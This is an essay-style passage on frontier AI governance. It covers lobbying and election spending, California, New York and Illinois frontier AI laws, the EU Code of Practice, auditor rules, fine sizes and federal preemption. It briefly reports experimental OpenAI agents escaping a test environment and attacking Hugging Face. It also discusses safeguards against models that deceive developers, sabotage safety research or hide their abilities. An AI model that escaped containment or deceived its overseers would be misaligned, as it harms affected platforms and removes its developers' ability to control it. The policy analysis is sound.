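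Insurance works only if insurers can observe what happens inside a developer, and few outsiders can. An insurer would also need to be able to pay $2,000 billion, or it would be as unable to cover the damage as the firm. Regulators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. However, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out that such a rule may keep parties with low assets out of an activity when they should be allowed in. In AI, the rule would favour the largest companies.

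Founders' beliefs may matter more than any of these. Many people at frontier developers think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a little concern for others is enough to change the firm's choice. If its managers counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as 12 cents of their own, they would spend 5, even with the race. But a founder who believes that AI is dangerous may also believe that a rival would handle it worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer who thinks that a rival's victory would be terrible has high enmity and therefore cuts safety to win.

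### Companies with a public purpose

Founders can leave or change their minds, so some have tried to write their concern for outsiders into the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, as is OpenAI's main business. Delaware law, which governs both, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This makes directors who give up some profit for safety easier to defend in court. But only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so people who fear harm from a model but own no shares can't enforce this duty.

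Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people without a financial stake in the company some power over its board. The trust's best-documented action is appointing directors, such as the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Apart from its role in outside reviews, it mostly hears about executives' decisions or advises on them. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust can make the board more cautious over several years, but it has little control over an imminent release.

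The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers on paper. Under the reorganisation of October 2025, this nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. It also received about a quarter of the company's shares. The money is for charity, but the foundation can give more if OpenAI grows quickly, so it isn't a neutral judge of how fast the company should go.

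An earlier episode suggests that such powers are hard to use. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but too little support among the staff and investors whom the company needed. Employee pressure, which later helped to stop a donation, can thus also protect an executive from the body meant to supervise him. These corporate forms do not change the costs in the worked example. They only make it easier for a board to choose the more expensive option, and the board still needs enough support to keep its seats.

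### How companies try to shape the law

Companies also try to influence the authorities above them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying the US federal government, and OpenAI reported $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. These sums are small for such companies, but they are growing. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

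Some of this lobbying could make AI safer. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers may need that protection before they can take precautions together. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and a bill to make data centre companies bear electricity costs that households now pay. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, notes that some companies favour more oversight. Some of this year's election spending also supported regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was exaggerating when he said in the investigation that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation.

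A more accurate criticism is Chesterman's (2026) observation, in *Architecture Without an Architect*, that technology companies increasingly accept the need for some regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal in practice. The worked example suggests why. In an unregulated race, the firm spends nothing on safety and bears a cost of 6. A rule that makes every competitor spend 5 would lower its cost to 5.6, so even a strict common rule is better for the firm than none. But a rule that makes them spend only 1 would lower its cost to 4, so a firm in this position can sincerely call for regulation and still fight to keep it mild.

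OpenAI's proposals of June 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. The company asks Congress to require annual outside audits and a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. It also opposes blanket protection from liability, which a company interested only in reducing its own costs would presumably welcome. But the federal evaluators would have no power to block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would also displace state laws on the same risks. In the terms of the example, the plan would bind all US rivals but let each choose how much risk to take.

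Spending on elections was much larger than spending on lobbying. Two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, took part in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's largest donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First relies heavily on Anthropic and people close to it. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

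Public First has spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future has spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million in spending on races for 68 seats in Congress. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state politics, to elect officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites the New York Times.

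The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI, had about $15 million of support from Public First's side, while Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that he lost 35% to 39%. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Leading the Future's attack on Bores helped to mobilise people who wanted stricter rules.

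Elsewhere, voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Many of the 41 were running in safe seats, so the total may overstate Leading the Future's influence. Public First could point to the election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on a candidate for governor who later supported state AI rules. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

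Money may be more effective at stopping laws than at passing them. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that wants no new safety law needs only enough allies to block one. But Leading the Future also wants a national law that overrides state laws, and that law would face the same obstacles. Its money is best suited, then, to preserving the current mix of state rules and federal inaction, which the network dislikes.

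Public First's spending makes the contest more even, but both networks depend largely on people who have made money from technology. Elinor Ostrom's principle that those affected by the rules should help to change them requires more than two opposing groups of developers and investors. Politicians who fear voters may still ignore donors from either network, and a survey cited by UA.News found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules.

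### Who has the least say

People in countries without frontier developers can't vote for the legislators who regulate the companies, and their markets are often too small for their governments to set conditions. International bodies do little to make up for this. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, all wealthy, belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred belonged to none. A failure in an American or Chinese model could still shut down a hospital in any of those hundred countries.

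Workers in rich countries can vote, and many have used local ballots to object to AI. Stan reports that voters in the midterms rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes give residents some control over where companies build, but none over what the models can do or whose jobs they replace. A union can bargain with an employer that buys a model, but not usually with the developer that sells it. OpenAI's researchers could threaten to join a competitor, but an office worker replaced by OpenAI's software can't put similar pressure on the company.

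Future people can't vote, boycott a product or sue. Their interests count only if someone alive today chooses to consider them, and a company with limited liability has no financial reason to do so. Suppose counting future generations raised the loss in the worked example tenfold, to $20,000 billion. Society's cost of spending nothing on safety would rise from $40 billion to $400 billion, but the company's would stay at $6 billion.

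## How laws turn a company's own rules into legal duties

People outside a frontier developer have little say over its safety framework, and without a law the company is free to ignore the framework. Three US states and the European Union now regulate these frameworks by law. They let the company write most of its framework but expect the company to follow it. Scholars of regulation call this enforced self-regulation.

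### Rules that the company writes and the state enforces

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving companies' own rules the force of law in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), an article on corporate crime. He thought that governments could not afford enough inspectors and that uniform rules fitted many firms badly. In his scheme, each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. A compliance group inside the company checks that the rules are followed and must tell the regulator if managers overrule it. Breaking the approved rules is against the law.

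Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea of enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted citizens' groups to be able to comment on a company's rules before the regulator approved them. They also treated it as a middle step. A regulator would first trust companies to regulate themselves, then enforce the companies' own rules if that failed, and finally impose its own rules on companies that still didn't cooperate.

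Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model described earlier, promises to screen biology questions with a classifier and later switches it off. If the promise was voluntary, outsiders can only complain. Under enforced self-regulation, the developer was free to choose the classifier, but switching it off breaks the law. Under a prescriptive rule, the legislature would have required a classifier and might have specified what share of dangerous questions it had to block. Prescription gives the public more certainty if lawmakers know which safeguard works. For frontier models they mostly don't, and a developer that finds a better safeguard shouldn't have to wait for a new statute to use it.

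### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

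A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

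Under California's act, a company's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards must follow when a model reaches them. No official has to approve the framework, although Braithwaite relied on such approval to keep weak rules from becoming law.

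The legislature notes in the act's findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. Lawmakers took a practice that companies had invented and made it compulsory, which is a clear case of mutual adjustment between companies and a government.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the Attorney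 General, and the company may not punish them for it.

The company can still change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy requires publication sooner, by the day a change takes effect.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers amended the bill while it was in progress. Among other changes, they limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections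 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack showed the effect of the narrow definition in California's SB 53. Unless such an attack injures someone or does over $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the company to get around its controls. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute each of those conditions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

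### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York adopted that law's revenue threshold. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

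New York kept a much shorter deadline for incidents, requiring developers to report one within 72 hours of determining that it occurred (New York Law Journal, 2025). The state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports on its work under the act, and the Attorney General can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act also takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers don't need a framework or an audit until January 2028. From then on, they must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a duty that neither California nor New York imposes, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also has rules on the auditor's access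 and on publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports that the version that passed the legislature gave companies 72 hours to report an incident. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general share oversight and enforcement.

Lawyers disagree about whether these acts amount to one standard or three. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's version as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three acts "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate, at least for the companies, because the acts share a basic design. A developer can largely satisfy all three by preparing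 one framework, hiring an auditor and reporting incidents within three days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws cover a developer if people in any of the three states can use its models, which in effect includes every major developer in the world.

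### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes substantive safety duties on developers whether or not they have promised anything. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

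The act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, each signatory writes a framework, carries it out and gives the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk and explain which tiers the company considers acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also send the office a report on each model. The public sees less than in California, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

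The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If a theft of weights hurt nobody, the company would therefore have to report it to the EU within five days but might not have to report it to California.

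Companies must obey the AI Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a signatory that breaks its own framework doesn't automatically break the law, because the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached a duty under the AI Act. The EU system combines enforced self-regulation with broad legal duties. It is closer to Braithwaite's scheme than the state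 laws are, because an official body at least reads the company's rules and can object to them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations |
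| Public documents | Framework; report on each new model | Framework and related safety information | Framework, model reports and audit results | Summaries, where needed |
| Must the company keep to its text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with annual audits | Yes, under the Code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney general and emergency agency | European Commission |
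| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Separate level for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

### Who audits the developers

An attorney general's office has few people who can judge whether a model's safeguards work. On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws meant to create a profession with this expertise. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405 regulates those who carry out audits.

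Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ enough technical experts and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in its own security. Working groups that advise on the standards must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the standards for the auditors who assess them.

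No company has to hire one of these organisations. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies have one reason to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 imposes compulsory rules on auditors rather than developers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from January 2029 without registering with the agency and paying a fee. SB 813 defines such an audit as one of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration isn't proof of skill, as recognition under SB 813 is meant to be, but it gives the public a place to report misconduct and lets the agency remove auditors from the register. A registered auditor may not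 seek a job with the company during the audit or take on work if a financial interest would probably affect its judgment. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but lawmakers removed that provision.

SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay the auditor at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. But an auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion might still lose next year's contract. METR avoids this problem by reviewing developers without payment, but unpaid reviewers can't easily grow to serve a whole industry. A state could make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company, but California chose not to.

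Illinois's compulsory audits begin on the day by which California must finish its rules for recognising auditors, so the first audits in Illinois may take place before California has recognised anyone. The Illinois audits check compliance, which largely means whether a company did what its framework and the act require. California's verification organisations are supposed to be able to assess the danger from the model itself, which is more useful to people at risk, but companies don't have to use them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were only a first step and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

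### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Once it is illegal for a company to break its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to run a particular test before every release. If it skips the test because it has found a better one, it has broken the law. A careful lawyer will therefore prefer to promise only "appropriate testing", because the Attorney General would then struggle to prove a violation whether the developer skipped the test for a good reason or a bad one.

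A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how a law can turn a company's own rules into legal duties. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "High" level for cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking that law, SB 53. The group said the framework required extra safeguards for such models, to guard against an AI that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

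OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk came together with an ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently over long periods, and that it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone.

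The unclear wording helped OpenAI, whichever reading was right. The company wrote the rule and then explained what it meant just as it threatened to become inconvenient. With a clearer text, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or openly amend the framework before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the claim is public. SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but none for breaking a framework, so a court would have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant.

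A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework as its binding document under the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold, but the promises about when Anthropic would delay a model and when it must accept an outside review are only in the voluntary policy. If Anthropic broke those promises, the Attorney General probably couldn't fine it for failing to comply with its framework.

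There is a decent argument for having both a voluntary document and an enforceable one. If a company could be fined for missing any goal it published, it would stop publishing goals, and the public would lose a useful standard for criticising it. SB 53 still limits what the voluntary document can say, because it forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. The drawback is that few customers, employees or journalists will know which of two similar documents is enforceable, and a company can take credit for the stricter one while being legally bound only by the other.

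OpenAI also split its documents. In its legal compliance document of May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, it promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of the tiers. The Midas Project again accused it of breaking the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it had published assessments of both models under its Preparedness Framework. But that framework doesn't include loss of control, one of the four categories in the Frontier Governance Framework.

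This second accusation looks stronger than the first because it depends much less on how one reads a sentence. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks and of the results. OpenAI might argue that its other assessments covered the same ground, but that would be hard to defend for loss of control.

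The case also suggests that the pressure on companies to write vague rules has limits. OpenAI wrote the new document after it had faced one accusation under SB 53, yet it still included tiers that outsiders could check for. It probably did so because the EU Code requires signatories to define tiers and names the same four risks. If so, OpenAI added the detail to meet the EU Code, and California law then made it an offence to ignore that detail, although neither the EU nor California planned this combination.

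Lawmakers could do more to discourage vague promises. They could restore Braithwaite's approval step, but updates would be slower and the regulator would need enough experts to judge the text. They could also require every framework to include a few specific items, such as a list of the tests the company will run. An easier remedy would be to borrow a rule from contract law, where courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If a statute had applied this rule to frameworks, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would have counted against the company.

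### How large the fines are

In the previous section's example, the firm paid for full precautions once the expected penalty exceeded $1.6 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove more than 1,600 violations and win the maximum for each. If it caught only one violation in ten, the firm would have to commit more than 16,000. New York's higher fines for repeat offences reduce the 1,600 to about 530. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, but even if a court counted each day as a new violation, California's fines would take more than four years to reach $1.6 billion. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a single maximum fine is 0.002% of that revenue.

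Europe's fines are much larger. A company with revenue of $100 billion could owe up to $3 billion. That would change the firm's choice in the example if the Commission catches and imposes the maximum fine on more than about 53% of offenders. If it does so for one in ten, the expected fine is $300 million, and the firm would save money by taking the risk.

These comparisons make the state laws look stronger than they are, because the fine in the example punished the firm for spending too little on safety, whereas California fines a firm for breaking its own framework. A firm that promises only cheap precautions and takes them owes nothing, however high the fine. Without a minimum standard for what frameworks must contain, larger fines could even do harm by giving companies more reason to make their promises vague. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, and the company has a 5% chance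 of breaking each one. It can expect to break one on average. Replacing 18 of the promises with vague language saves it at most $0.9 million in expected fines under California's current maximum, which is too little to justify the embarrassment. If the maximum were $16 billion, the same change would save up to $14.4 billion.

Lawsuits under older laws may worry developers more than the fines in SB 53. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. OpenAI responded, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a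 developer violates its own framework, but here the state is also asking for court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what a company promised, so a vague framework offers no protection against it.

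## When a higher authority overrides rules made below it

Congress can override California's law on safety frameworks. Governments can also undermine company rules, by refusing to buy from a developer whose rules they dislike or by prosecuting rivals who adopt a rule together under competition law. Under Elinor Ostrom's seventh principle, higher authorities should accept people's right to make their own rules, but that doesn't mean every local rule should be kept.

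Overriding a local rule is easiest to defend when the rule harms outsiders who had no say in it, as when a village diverts a river that the next village needs. A higher authority also has good reason to step in when two sets of rules conflict or a problem is too large for any smaller body to handle. Even then, it should replace what it overrides with something at least as good. A government that abolishes a village's catch limits but sends no inspectors leaves the fish less protected than before.

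### Floors, ceilings and conflicts

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state rules on any subject within its powers. If Congress sets a floor, stricter state laws stand, but if it sets a ceiling, states can't go further than the federal rule. If Congress says nothing about state law, conflict preemption applies, and courts set aside a state law if nobody can obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's aims.

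Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's deadline would stand if the federal law were a floor, which lets states be stricter, but not if it were a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress didn't say which it was, New York's deadline would probably stand, because a developer could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours. A court might still strike it down if it found that Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate.

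A moratorium goes further than an ordinary ceiling because it stops the states from regulating without supplying any federal rules.

### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

Congress first considered a moratorium. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz wanted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, writes that this provision in a budget bill would have taken funding from states that kept regulating. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes broad preemption. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, to remove the provision.

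President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the task force existed by January 2026, but that the Commerce Department's review of "onerous" laws, due within 90 days, had stalled.

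Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had filed over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which relies mainly on notices, in May 2026. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses complained. Seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

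In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a statute based on a four-page framework, under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their product. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, decide where data centres go, and set rules for the AI they buy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The dispute crosses party lines. Republican-governed Texas had passed its own AI law with bipartisan support, and a law professor quoted in WTOP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) expected the framework to override parts of it.

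Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, partly because of the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the bill would have displaced any state law specifically targeting the development of AI models, but only for three years, and states could still have regulated how people use AI.

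In return, the draft would have given large developers federal duties much like California's and required them to hire licensed auditors. These transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. Within two weeks, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent had asked Congress to drop the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

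The two sponsors rewrote the clause and introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. Under section 9(b), states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and rules on government purchases. According to a press release from Trahan's office, the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. The sponsors' summary, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

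The July clause covers less than the June one, but it has no end date. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that preemption would begin at once, while the federal market for licensed auditors would take years to set up. The bill gives officials 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Until the auditors were ready, states could not fill the gap with audits of their own.

Carson also feared that the clause would override laws about ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives this some support. Its passage on incident reporting covers safety or security incidents "involving an AI model", which could be any model, while the federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers. If a state required the maker of a small diagnostic model to report security breaches, a court might strike down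 the requirement even though the act has no rule to replace it.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that made the bill's protections a minimum for state laws rather than a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November, and the July bill will lapse in January when the current Congress ends.

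The July bill has no three-year limit, although people still argue about one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, attacked such a clause. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. His objection fits the June draft and would apply more strongly to section 9, which has no time limit. Neither he nor Butler, another panelist, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

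### Whether Utah's bill would have stood

Fiefia had a personal interest in the question because he wrote HB 286, a frontier AI bill that failed in Utah in early 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its terms. The bill used the same computing threshold as California's law and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. If minors could foreseeably use a chatbot with a million monthly users, its developer would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

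The table estimates what each federal proposal would have done to the bill if Utah had passed it.

| Federal measure | Safety plan and incident reports | Child protection plan | Whistleblowers' right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Lost, or kept at the cost of federal money | The same | The same |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Stand, but Utah risks a lawsuit and broadband money | The same | The same |
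| White House framework, March 2026, if enacted | Fall | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| June draft | Fall for three years | Probably stands | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Fall, with no end date | Stands | Probably stands |
| Trahan's floor, November | Stand only if more protective than federal law | Stands | Probably stands |

According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the moratorium exempted some laws that treated AI the same way as comparable systems without AI. HB 286 singled out AI developers, so the exemption wouldn't have covered it. The child protection plan would be more likely to survive under the later bills. DLA Piper's *US Federal* interprets the June draft as leaving state chatbot laws in place, and the July bill expressly protects rules on harm to minors. Whistleblowing isn't among the three areas that the July bill bars states from regulating.

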